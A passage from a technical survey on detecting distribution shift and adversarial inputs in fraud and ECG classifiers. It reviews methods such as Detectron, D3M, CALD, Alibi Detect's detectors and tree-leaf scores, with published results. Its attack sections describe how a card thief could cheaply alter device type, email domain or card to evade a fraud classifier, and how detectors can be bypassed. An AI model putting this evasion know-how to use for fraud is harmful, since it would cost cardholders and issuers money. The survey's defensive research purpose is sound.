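If the new payments resemble thousands of training payments, $g$ cannot classify them as fraudulent without making errors on the training data, but it can if they are fuel-card payments and the training data contain none. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers, each on the rows where the earlier ones agreed with $f$. It raises an alarm if the share of disagreements exceeds the 95th percentile of the shares for 100 batches of familiar data. A second version applies a KS test to the entropy of the averaged predictions.

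They tested both versions on a dataset of heart patients from several countries, where the classifier performs worse at the new hospitals. The table shows the share of small batches in which each method detected the shift, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the classifier's outputs | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Entropy of several ordinary networks | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
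| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Detectron is very sensitive, but this experiment doesn't test whether it raises alarms for harmless drift, because every shift tested was harmful. The accompanying theorem proves only that excess disagreement implies a change in the inputs. The classifier may still be right about inputs whose labels its training data don't determine.

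*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that avoids training new models for each batch. D3M learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer, draws many alternative sets of predictions from it and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the usual predictions. It needs no training data after deployment, which matters if a hospital is not allowed to keep patient records on the monitoring device.

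On hospital data, D3M mostly ignored a harmless change. A model trained on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little performance in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was tested on older patients, its performance fell and D3M raised alarms, but so did every other method in the comparison.

D3M's results on the heart patients are weaker than the paper suggests. It detected 38%, 25% and 69% of the batches of 10, 20 and 50 patients, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points between runs. The paper sets the false positive rate at 10%, but its figures for the competing methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. The paper also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, the best method in the table above.

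For tabular foundation models, Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD in *When to Trust a PFN*. It briefly retrains the model's decoder, the part that produces the predictions, with two goals. The decoder should stay correct on a small set of labelled familiar rows, called the anchor, and abandon its original predictions on the new batch. If the new rows are familiar, the second goal interferes with the first and the loss on the anchor stays high. If they are unfamiliar, the goals hardly conflict and the anchor loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is unusually low compared with the losses for $K$ batches of familiar data. If the test's level is set to $\alpha$, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, which is 6% for $\alpha = 5\%$ and $K = 99$.

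In tests on 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and had the best balance between detecting them and ignoring harmless ones. But for the main comparison, the researchers chose the learning rate using known shifted data, so the false alarm guarantee does not apply there. The theorem about detection covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. A version of TabPFN pretrained to cope with drift did 1.4 points worse on the shifted data on average, so adapting the model does not replace monitoring it.

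All three methods assume that the classifier fails where its training data don't clearly determine the answer. The grocery fraud breaks this assumption, because the training data contain many small grocery purchases and strongly support an answer that is now out of date.

### Predicting the errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the classifier's errors. They use it only to flag rows on which a large error is likely, because ranking rows by risk is easier than predicting exact errors. On labelled data, they measure the share of rows that the model flags correctly, $c$, and wrongly, $b$. If it flags a share $a_t$ of the first $t$ rows after deployment, the method raises an alarm when

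$$a_t - b - w_t > c + \varepsilon$$

where $w_t$ allows for sampling error and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Suppose the model flags 10% of the labelled payments, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it later flags 15%, the estimated share of large errors rises from 8% to 13%. This assumes that the share of wrong flags has not risen. If the classifier handles all the additional flagged payments correctly, the alarm is false.

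The researchers tested the method on US census data. For each state, they trained a classifier on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then applied it to the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The method raises alarms cautiously, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

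### Tracking the true error

With labels, the issuer can test for harm directly, whatever its cause. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper bound $U$ on the original risk and a lower bound $L_t$ on the average risk since deployment, and raise an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the issuer can check it after every label. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level $\delta$, even if the data keep drifting in harmless ways. The proof assumes a bounded loss and independent observations. The tests on real data used only images. Some visible distortions did little harm, while just moving handwritten digits to one side did the most.

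Suppose the classifier missed 30% of 1,000 frauds in a test before deployment. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and an allowance for sampling error, the alarm limit is a miss rate of about 39%. If the classifier now misses half of all frauds, a single check at a prearranged time needs about 160 labelled frauds for the lower bound on the miss rate to exceed this limit, and continuous checking needs more.

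Like DDM, the test responds slowly to late changes. If the classifier misses 30% of frauds for a year and 60% from then on, the average miss rate since deployment takes 73 days to exceed 35%, even without any sampling error. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Like the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, this guarantees only that the expected time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a related method whose expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

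A second model can make scarce labels go further. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine $n$ labelled rows with $N$ unlabelled rows $\tilde x_j$, for which the second model supplies labels $\tilde y_j$:

$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) - \eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big]$$

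Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose a cardiologist finds that the ECG classifier is wrong on 9% of 100 recordings. The second model disagrees with the classifier on 6% of these recordings but on only 4% of 5,000 unlabelled ones, which suggests that the 100 were harder than average. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated error rate is 4% + 9% − 6% = 7%.

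If the labelled rows are a random sample of current data, the estimate is correct on average however poor the second model is, but a poor one makes it less precise. The classifier cannot serve as its own second model if the loss counts errors, because the two sets of predictions would always match and both correction terms would be zero. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images, language models and telecommunications, so its value for tabular data is still an open question.

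### A few fresh labels or none

For the hospital, a small stream of labels is worth the cost. If a cardiologist reads 50 randomly chosen recordings a week, the hospital has 100 labels after two weeks. Suppose it raises an alarm when the classifier got 11 or more of these recordings wrong. The chance of an alarm is 1.1% if the error rate is still 5%, and 90% if it has risen to 15%. Repeated checks would need a stricter limit to keep false alarms this rare. The test can detect any kind of drift that raises the error rate this much, including changes in the relation between recordings and diagnoses.

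Random labelling works less well for the issuer because fraud is rare. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, the issuer would have to investigate about 32,000 random payments to find 160 frauds. Disputes provide these labels with little extra work, but weeks late, so label-free tests can raise an alarm sooner. The issuer can use alarms from these tests to decide when to investigate more payments, and use the labels to decide whether to retrain. It should keep collecting labels when there are no alarms, since the grocery fraud would not trigger one.

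Disputes also cover only payments that went through, so a rise in wrongly blocked payments can go unnoticed. To measure it, the issuer has to contact a random sample of cardholders whose payments it blocked, or let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block.

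## What does a realistic attack on a table or a time series look like?

The grocery fraud worked because thieves changed their habits while the classifier stayed the same. A thief can also alter a single payment until the classifier accepts it. To test a classifier or a detector against this, the issuer must decide which alterations to permit. If it permits too few, the classifier looks safer than it is, and if it permits too many, the test includes payments that nobody could make.

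Research on images has a standard answer. The altered image $x'$ must stay close to the original $x$,

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $p$ sets how changes to single pixels add up (with $p=\infty$, only the largest one counts). If $\varepsilon$ is small, people don't notice the change, and the picture still shows the same thing. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this rule makes little sense for tables. Nobody can say whether a change from \$200 to \$201 is "invisible", or a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. The thief may not care either. If a payment of \$2,000 gets through, it doesn't matter to him that it no longer resembles the \$200 payment he started from.

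### What a thief can change, and at what price

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and described three limits on altering a row. The attacker cannot change some columns, such as a date of birth. Every value must have the right type and fall within its allowed range. The row must also obey any rules between columns.

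The table applies these limits to a thief who shops online with a stolen card number, and lists what each change costs him. Kireev and colleagues estimated the dollar prices, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Column | What the thief can do | Permitted values | Must agree with | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | buy less or split the purchase | positive, two decimals | card limit | less loot per payment |
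| Hour | wait | 0 to 23 | time of the last payment | the cardholder may block the card |
| Merchant type | use another shop | codes on the list | merchant's country | goods that are harder to resell |
| Device type | fake it with software | types on the list | browser | \$0.10 |
| Email domain | open a new account | real domains | – | \$0.20 |
| Card type | buy another stolen card | types on the list | card number | \$20 |
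| Days since previous purchase | wait, or buy something first | whole numbers from 0 | payment history | time or a purchase |
| Customer's average amount | make more payments | positive | payment history | those payments |
| Age of the account | nothing | – | age of the card | – |

Many of these columns change together. A new card comes with another customer's history, so the last three columns change too. Splitting a purchase also affects other columns. Suppose the cardholder has made 50 payments averaging 40 euros, and the thief splits 900 euros into three payments of 300 on the same day. The second row must then show 0 days since the previous purchase and an average of $(50 \cdot 40 + 300)/51 = 45.10$ euros, and the third an average of 50 euros. An attack program that edits only the amount would leave the average at 40 in all three rows, a result the payment system would never produce.

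Kireev and colleagues replace the distance limit with money. The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its changes, and its utility is the gain $g$ minus that cost:

$$c(x,x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i,x'_i), \qquad u(x') = g(x) - c(x,x')$$

The costs can be asymmetric, since a thief can wait until the afternoon but can't go back to the morning. He attacks only if his utility is at least some margin $\tau$, so his budget for each payment is $g(x)-\tau$. Even with a margin of zero, he wouldn't buy a \$20 card to get a \$15 purchase through, but he might buy one for a \$900 purchase. The issuer doesn't need to know the thief's exact costs, because a classifier that withstands the attack when those costs are underestimated also withstands a thief with higher costs.

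One test used about 600,000 card transactions from the public IEEE-CIS dataset. The attacker could change the device type, email domain and card, and gained the amount of the payment if the attack succeeded. A budget of \$10 was too little for a new card, so the attacker could make only changes that cost a few dimes. These were enough to succeed on 45% of the transactions that the classifiers had got right, averaged over three kinds of classifier. A budget of \$30 raised this to 57%. Against TabNet, a neural network for tables, the attacker could turn nearly every transaction into a successful attack, with an average profit of \$125.

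The profit estimate is probably too high, because thieves rarely get full price for stolen goods they resell. The undefended baseline was also a weak classifier, right on 75.5% of transactions where guessing would give 50%. Blanking out the three changeable columns lowered its accuracy to 68.5% but left the attacker nothing to change. On a dataset of Twitter bots, the same step lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The issuer can run this check in an afternoon, and may find that its classifier loses little accuracy without the columns that are cheapest to fake.

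Researchers disagree about whether an altered row must keep its true class. Dyrmishi and colleagues require this for an attack to be realistic. If a loan application changes from "employed" to "unemployed", for example, a refusal may be correct. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement and ask only whether the attacker can make the change and afford it. The choice makes no difference for stolen-card payments, which remain fraudulent whatever the thief changes. It matters for loans, because an applicant who really earns more is a better risk. Approving her is correct, but approving an applicant who invented the income is an error.

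### Success rates when rows must be possible

The 53 studies in the review contain 61 attacks. Nineteen of the attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error, and 13 of those adapt methods from images. Feasibility is a main theme in 23 of the papers, but only one explicitly examines plausibility, meaning whether an expert would find the altered row believable. Five of the studies concern finance. Only 21 of the attacks have public code, so the issuer can't easily rerun most of them on its own data.

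In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran an image attack called HopSkipJump on tabular data without adapting it. Their classifier, a boosted-tree model, used four columns to sort network connections by type of intrusion. The attack changed the classifier's answer on 81.8% of 1,000 rows, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. When the researchers then forced the values back into a valid form, the share of changed answers fell to 42.9%.

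Realistic attacks can be strong. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed 89.2% of the classifier's answers and cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%. It took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. The researchers' tool, AURORA, rates robustness from 0 to 100 and discounts alterations that are invalid or too large. In the worst case, the classifier scored 73 against the unadapted image attacks and 13 against the attacks fitted to tables. A developer who tested it with only the unadapted attacks would therefore have judged a very fragile classifier to be robust.

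These results come from one classifier and one dataset, and AURORA's test for realism is loose. Replacing one category with another counts as a distance of 2, and the limit for this table is about 4, so a connection can have both its protocol and its state replaced and still count as fully realistic. AURORA also doesn't check whether the new protocol and state can occur together. A2PM uses combinations of categories that occur in the data, but the repaired HopSkipJump doesn't, so some of its 42.9% may be connections that cannot exist.

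*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) takes rules between columns into account. The attack first mines these rules from the training data. It then searches for a way to make a neural network misclassify a row by altering few columns, and no numeric column by more than a thirtieth of its range. Finally, a logic solver adjusts the altered row to satisfy any rules the change broke. The paper tests the attack on tables of phishing websites, bank customers and incomes from the US census. Each cell below gives the percentage of altered rows that the network misclassified, followed by the percentage that were misclassified and also obeyed the mined rules.

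| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, a standard image attack | 100 / 0.3 | 100 / 4.9 | 100 / 3.5 |
| CaFA without the mined rules | 94.0 / 47.4 | 78.1 / 16.0 | 87.5 / 20.4 |
| CaFA | 63.5 / 58.5 | 44.7 / 27.3 | 65.2 / 32.4 |

The image attack looks unbeatable only if one ignores whether the rows it produces could exist. Just altering fewer columns helps a great deal, because each change can break a rule that real rows follow. Against TabNet, the full system had a success rate of 44% on phishing and incomes and 18% on the bank table. As the paper defines these rates, they seem to include rows that the network misclassified before any attack. Those rows made up 11% of the bank table, so the real effect there may be well below 27%.

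Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute the conclusion of earlier work that rules relating columns protect a classifier. With the type of rules used in that work, their attack, CaFA, succeeded on 88% of the phishing rows, while the earlier attacks succeeded on at most 60%.

### Checking the rules as a detector

The issuer could use the rules for defence by flagging every payment that breaks one. The CaFA experiments give an idea of how well this would work. The researchers took rows from the bank table and changed each so that it broke one of four known rules. They counted how many of the changed rows the mined rules caught and how many genuine rows those rules flagged by mistake.

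| Number of mined checks | Corrupted rows caught | Genuine rows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 0.9% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 11.7% |
| 3.5 million | 100% | 85.6% |

An FPR of 11.7% would mean 1,170 false alarms among 10,000 normal payments. These occur because mining finds rules that usually hold as well as rules that always hold. Even one of the four known rules, that students are single and at most 35 years old, holds for only 99.8% of the bank's customers, and the rest may be older or married students. Rules that the issuer writes from the design of its own system, such as that a card can't be older than its account, should cause almost no false alarms.

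Such a check catches impossible rows, whether they come from a software fault, tampering with data on its way to the classifier, or a careless attack. At least 95% of the rows PGD produced broke a mined rule. The check misses possible rows that an attacker has chosen carefully. On the phishing table, 93% of CaFA's rows passed, compared with 95% of genuine rows.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the attack on 11 real phishing websites and succeeded on up to about 55% of them. For one site, they made the web address one character longer, with one digit fewer, and added an email function to code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before. The altered row accurately described a real page, so it couldn't break a correct rule. The mined rules did not help the attackers here either. They were too coarse to include, for instance, that two shares of a page's links can't add up to more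 than 100%.

A card thief is in the same position as the owner of that website. He makes payments, and the payment system computes the rows in the issuer's table, so they automatically obey the system's rules. Only values he supplies himself can break those rules, such as a faked device type that contradicts the browser. Rule checking takes little effort and is worth having, but it mainly protects the data pipeline. To catch a carefully chosen payment, the issuer needs a detector that can pick up subtler traces, such as one trained to detect adversarial inputs.

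### Altered recordings

In a recording, a reading has no price of its own, so similarity matters again, at least if a cardiologist may look at the trace. The first researchers simply took over the rule from images. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) defines an attack as the smallest disturbance $\eta$ that changes the classifier's answer:

$$\min_{\eta}\ \lVert \eta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\eta) \ne f(x)$$

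It mentions only one earlier work on the subject, from 2018. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) adapted image attacks to the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive and found that neural networks for time series are vulnerable too. In its opening example, a slight change to a spectrograph of Robusta beans makes a network classify them as Arabica. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) extended the attacks to classical classifiers, which are harder to attack because an attacker can't compute a gradient through them.

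Comparing two recordings point by point exaggerates harmless shifts in time and can make a dangerous change look small. In the simplified heartbeat $(0,1,0,0,3,0,0,0)$, the 1 stands for the P wave, a small bump before the main peak, and the 3 stands for the peak. A missing P wave can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, and a longer gap between the P wave and the peak can mean that the heart conducts the signal too slowly. Either change gives the recording a different true class, so a new answer from the classifier might be correct.

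Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for shifts by stretching the two series until they match as well as possible. It fills in a table of costs,

$$D(i,j) = (x_i - x'_j)^2 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

and the last entry is the distance. Each step moves forward in one series or in both, so one reading can match several, but the order stays the same. The table compares the original beat with four altered ones. The fourth column permits DTW to match only readings that are at most one step apart.

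| Altered beat | Squared distance, point by point | DTW | DTW, one step at most | Mean (originally 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything one step later | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P wave removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Peak two steps later, P wave in place | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Played backwards | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Measured point by point, the harmless shift is as far from the original beat as the beat played backwards, and the dangerous removal of the P wave is the smallest change. Plain DTW permits the shift but also the delayed peak, because stretching a flat part of the signal adds nothing to the distance. When DTW limits stretching, a maximum distance below 1 permits the shift and rules out the other three changes. The right stretching limit depends on the sampling rate. At 500 readings a second, 10 steps are 20 milliseconds, much less than a clinically important delay between the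 P wave and the peak.

DTW distance is awkward to optimise because a small change in the series can change which readings match. An attacker can avoid this by fixing the matching in advance, which makes the distance an ordinary sum of squares. The true DTW distance can only be equal to this sum or smaller, so if the sum is within the limit, the DTW distance is too.

Another option is to limit how far summary statistics may move, such as the mean, the variance or the highest value:

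$$\lvert S_k(x') - S_k(x) \rvert \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for each statistic } S_k$$

In the example, a limit on the mean would exclude the missing P wave but accept the rest, including the beat played backwards. Adding statistics that depend on time doesn't necessarily help, because playing a series backwards doesn't change the correlations between neighbouring readings or the strength of any frequency. Such limits suit the steady hum of a machine better than an ECG, where the diagnosis depends on the order of the waves.

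The hospital should also ask how an attacker would reach the signal. Somebody who can edit the stored file could replace it with a healthy person's recording, and a test limited to small changes would miss that attack. Somebody who can only cause interference at the electrodes doesn't control when the next beat comes, so the disturbance has to work at any point in the heartbeat. It also has to survive the device's filters. To test this, the hospital can add the disturbance at random moments, before any filtering, and count how often the classifier's answer changes. A cardiologist can then read a mix of altered and untouched recordings without knowing which are which. If her diagnosis changes too, the classifier's new answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

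## How do detectors recognise adversarial inputs?

Detectors for adversarial inputs all assume that altering an input to make the classifier err also leaves a trace that normal inputs lack. An attacker searches for the classifier's weak spots, so his inputs may fall where ordinary customers' inputs rarely do. But a trace isn't guaranteed, because a thief might happen to buy exactly what the cardholder would have bought.

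### Where detectors look

Detectors can look for signs of an attack in the input itself, but many alterations are too small to change ordinary scores noticeably. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, report this problem for reconstruction error on images. They compare an input with normal inputs of the class that the classifier predicts. If an attacker alters a handwritten 6 so that the classifier reads it as a 7, the image still looks like a normal digit but not like a normal 7. The issuer could likewise compare a payment that the classifier labels "legitimate" only with legitimate payments.

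Other detectors examine the activations in the network's hidden layers, for example with the class-wise Mahalanobis distance also used for OOD detection. Activations near the input retain more evidence of the attack, but their distribution is hard to model. The distribution is simpler near the output, but the attack has largely taken effect by then, so an altered cat image that the network labels a dog has activations close to those of real dog images. In image experiments, Wang and colleagues found that attacks were harder to detect in layers closer to the output.

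A third approach tests how stable the prediction is, for instance by adding random noise to the input. Suppose an attacker stops as soon as the predicted class changes, leaving the altered input only 0.1 standard deviations of the noise beyond the decision boundary. About 46% of its noisy copies return to the original class, whereas only 0.1% of the noisy copies of a normal input three standard deviations from the boundary change class. An attacker can evade this test by moving the input three standard deviations past the boundary.

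Detectors also differ in their training data. Some learn from examples of known attacks and may miss unfamiliar ones. Others learn only from normal data, which suits an issuer without a collection of past attacks.

### Alibi Detect's adversarial autoencoder

The library's main adversarial detector, `AdversarialAE`, tests stability with an autoencoder instead of noise. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that an autoencoder trained, as usual, to minimise reconstruction error is a poor choice for this. Such an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so it may also reproduce the attacker's alteration.

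They train the autoencoder $A$ to preserve the classifier's predictions. If $M(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives for $x$, the training loss is

$$L(x) = D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M(A(x))\big), \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The classifier stays fixed while the autoencoder learns. Training needs normal inputs but neither their true classes nor examples of attacks.

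After training, the same divergence serves as the score. Suppose the classifier gives a payment a 90% probability of being legitimate and a 10% probability of being fraudulent. If it gives the reconstruction 20% and 80%, the score is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} = 1.15$$

If it gives the reconstruction 85% and 15%, the score is only 0.011.

The reconstruction need not resemble the input, and on images it can look like noise. Vacanti and Van Looveren argue that this is why the method works. The attacker fits the alteration to the decision boundary near $x$, but the boundary has a different shape near the reconstruction, so the alteration stops working there.

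The loss doesn't enforce this, however. An autoencoder that preserved every prediction, right or wrong, would have a loss of zero and detect nothing. The method relies on the autoencoder failing to preserve the classifier's wrong predictions. This is plausible because the autoencoder was trained only on normal inputs, but it needs testing for each classifier.

As with the isolation forest, the user sets the threshold by entering the percentage of a batch that is normal. Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder* suggests entering about 95 even if the whole batch is normal, because some normal inputs get high scores. For instance, a training input may score high because the classifier misclassified it and its reconstruction brings out features of the correct class. At 95%, the issuer should expect about 500 alarms among 10,000 normal payments.

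The detector can also correct the classifier. If the score is above the threshold, the `correct` function returns the classifier's prediction for the reconstruction. Otherwise, it returns the prediction for the original input. In the example above, a score of 1.15 would change the answer from "legitimate" to "fraudulent". Not every alarm changes the answer, because both predictions can favour the same class. When the prediction for the original input is 90% and 10%, the prediction for the reconstruction can favour the other class only if the score is above 0.37.

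Correcting a suspicious input lets the system classify it without waiting for a person, but the result is hard to check. For example, a cardiologist can't read a reconstructed ECG that looks like noise. A hospital would do better to use the detector only to raise alarms and send the flagged recordings to a cardiologist, who can read the originals.

### The results of 2020

Vacanti and Van Looveren tested the method on three sets of small images, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 56-layer network called ResNet-56. They used two strong attacks, Carlini–Wagner (C&W) and SLIDE, which are designed to find small changes to an image that alter the classifier's answer. In these grey-box tests, the attacker did not know the defence. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent and the detector's AUROC.

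| Images, attack | No attack | Attack, no defence | Ordinary autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, C&W | 99.3 | 0.6 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST, C&W | 93.6 | 10.5 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 93.2 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 80.5 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 93.2 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 81.6 | 0.888 |

The special loss made almost no difference on the two easier datasets. It made a large difference on CIFAR-10, but perhaps not for the reason Vacanti and Van Looveren give. With the ordinary autoencoder, accuracy was between 16.1 and 16.6% for all the attacks they tried, including a cruder one at three strengths. If the alterations had survived reconstruction, accuracy would probably have varied with the attack. More likely, the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions were too poor for the ResNet-56 to recognise.

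Two refinements raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy by another one or two points. One also matches the activations in a hidden layer. The other sharpens the classifier's probabilities during training by raising them to a power and rescaling them. With a power of 2, for example, 90% and 10% become 98.8% and 1.2%. Too much sharpening can make wrong predictions look certain.

The paper also reports white-box attacks, in which the attacker knew both the classifier and the defence. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77 for C&W and 0.73 for SLIDE. The abstract concludes that the method still detects such attacks, but they targeted only the classifier's prediction for the reconstructed image. Accuracy on the reconstructions fell to almost 0%, while accuracy on the altered images themselves stayed at 90.6% for C&W and 92.3% for SLIDE.

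An attack of this kind makes detection easier because it makes the two predictions disagree. If the classifier correctly gives an altered payment a 90% probability of fraud, but the attack lowers the probability for the reconstruction to 20%, the score is again 1.15. The correction step, if the issuer uses it, would then replace the correct prediction with the wrong one. To avoid detection, a thief needs the classifier to rate both the payment and its reconstruction as probably legitimate. Probabilities of 90% and 85%, for example, would give a score of 0.011. The experiment did not test an attack on both predictions at once, so the AUROC values of 0.77 and 0.73 don't show how well the detector would withstand one.

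Vacanti and Van Looveren also replaced the autoencoder with a version from earlier in its training. On the images made to defeat the later version, accuracy rose from almost 0% to 68% for C&W and 74% for SLIDE. They suggest letting several versions vote. This helps against an attacker who has prepared for only one version, but an attacker who knows about the vote can target the majority.

### A second classifier instead of a reconstruction

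The library's other adversarial detector, `ModelDistillation`, replaces the autoencoder with a second, usually simpler classifier $M'$. According to Seldon's *Model Distillation*, the second classifier learns to reproduce the first one's class probabilities, and the score measures how far the two disagree on a new input:

$$s(x) = D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M'(x)\big)$$

If the issuer's classifier gives probabilities of 90% and 10% and the simpler one gives 20% and 80%, the score is again 1.15. The user sets the threshold in the same way, but this method has no reconstruction or correction step.

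Alibi Detect's manual page *alibi_detect.ad.model_distillation module* also lists cross-entropy as an option for the score. Cross-entropy equals the divergence plus the entropy of the first classifier's prediction, so an ambiguous input can score high even if the two classifiers agree. If both classifiers give one of two classes a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0 and the cross-entropy is 0.69. If they give it 90% and 85%, the cross-entropy is only 0.34. The divergence, which is the default, is therefore better for finding disagreement.

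The method assumes that an alteration designed to fool the first classifier won't fool the second. This is doubtful because adversarial inputs often transfer between models. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* found that altered series designed for one network architecture can also fool others. A second classifier that closely copies the first is more likely to share its weaknesses, while one that copies it poorly will also disagree with it on many normal inputs. The method also misses a thief who imitates the cardholder's habits, because two well-trained classifiers will both accept the payment.

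Seldon's *Model Distillation drift detector on CIFAR-10* applies the score to batches. It calls a corrupted image harmful if the corruption changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong, and harmless if the answer stays right. A KS test compares the scores of 100 images with those of 1,000 reference images. The test clearly detected harmful corruption once it affected 20 to 30% of the batch, and mostly did not flag harmless corruption. A comparison with the classifier's plain confidence would be useful, because images whose answers changed under corruption probably lay near the decision boundary to begin with.

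There is little evidence on how well either detector works on tabular data. Seldon states that the adversarial autoencoder works well on it, but the detector's page lists only an image example. Seldon recommends distillation for text and time series because it doesn't require reconstructing the input, but demonstrates it only on images. The software expects the classifier to be a Keras neural network. Training the autoencoder requires gradients through the classifier, which boosted trees don't provide. Distillation needs only the classifier's outputs, so an issuer with a tree model could write its own version.

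### Attacks on tables

A detector for tree ensembles can use the leaves that an input reaches. Each tree assigns the input to one leaf, and the list of leaves $(l_1,\dots,l_M)$ across the $M$ trees determines the prediction. The number of possible lists grows quickly with the number of trees. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) counted 385,214 for eight small trees built on a housing table with 20,600 rows. Most possible lists therefore never occur in the training data.

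They suspect that adversarial inputs exploit these unseen combinations. Most leaves favour one class, and a small, well-chosen change can move a payment across split points in many trees at once. The result is a mixture of leaves that no genuine payment produced. Their score is the number of leaves in which a new row differs from the most similar training row of the predicted class:

$$s(x) = \min_{x' \in R_{\hat y}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[l_m(x) \ne l_m(x')\big]$$

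Here $R_{\hat y}$ contains the training rows that the model correctly assigned to class $\hat y$. In a model with 50 trees, a normal payment might share 47 leaves with its closest match and score 3, while an altered one might share 30 and score 20. The method needs no second model, and computing a score took less than a millisecond in the experiments.

Devos and colleagues used eight datasets, two made of image pixels and none about payments. The attacker knew the tree model but not the detector. For each test row, one attack found the smallest change that altered the model's prediction, and two others allowed larger changes. Overall, the leaf score was the best detector for boosted trees, random forests and a type of forest designed to resist attack.

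The model's own uncertainty detected the smallest adversarial changes well, because they leave a row just past the decision boundary. On a dataset of speech sounds, an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 averaged 0.017 for normal rows and 0.68 for rows with these small changes. With the largest changes, the average fell to 0.008, which is lower than for normal rows. Isolation forests and another outlier detector did poorly in most tests, except when large changes moved rows far from the training data.

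The leaf score may perform worse for the issuer than it did in the paper, for two reasons. First, the attack limited the size of each change, but the paper does not describe any check that the changed rows still followed the rules between columns. Attacks that ignore such rules often produce impossible rows, as Silva and colleagues point out, and these may be easier to detect than possible ones. Second, the score is a nearest-neighbour distance, so a new customer's ordinary payments may also score high. The researchers split rows at random and did not test this.

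In *TAD*, Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022) attach several small detectors to a neural network that classifies traffic for intrusion detection. Each detector is a copy of part of the network, retrained to separate normal from altered traffic. Unlike the methods above, this requires examples of attacks, though they also tested it on attacks missing from the training data. They assume the attacker knows the classifier but not the detectors, arguing that intrusion systems tend to use well-known models, whereas there is no standard defence for an attacker to guess.

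One of their rules for combining the detectors, the Dempster–Shafer rule, shows what several detectors can add. If two detectors consider traffic adversarial with beliefs of 80% and 70%, the average is 75%. The rule multiplies the beliefs on each side and rescales them:

$$\frac{0.8 \cdot 0.7}{0.8 \cdot 0.7 + 0.2 \cdot 0.3} = 0.90$$

This is reasonable if the detectors provide independent evidence, but exaggerated if they use the same information. Consistent with this, using several detectors helped more when the network processed parts of the input in parallel, so that each detector received different information.

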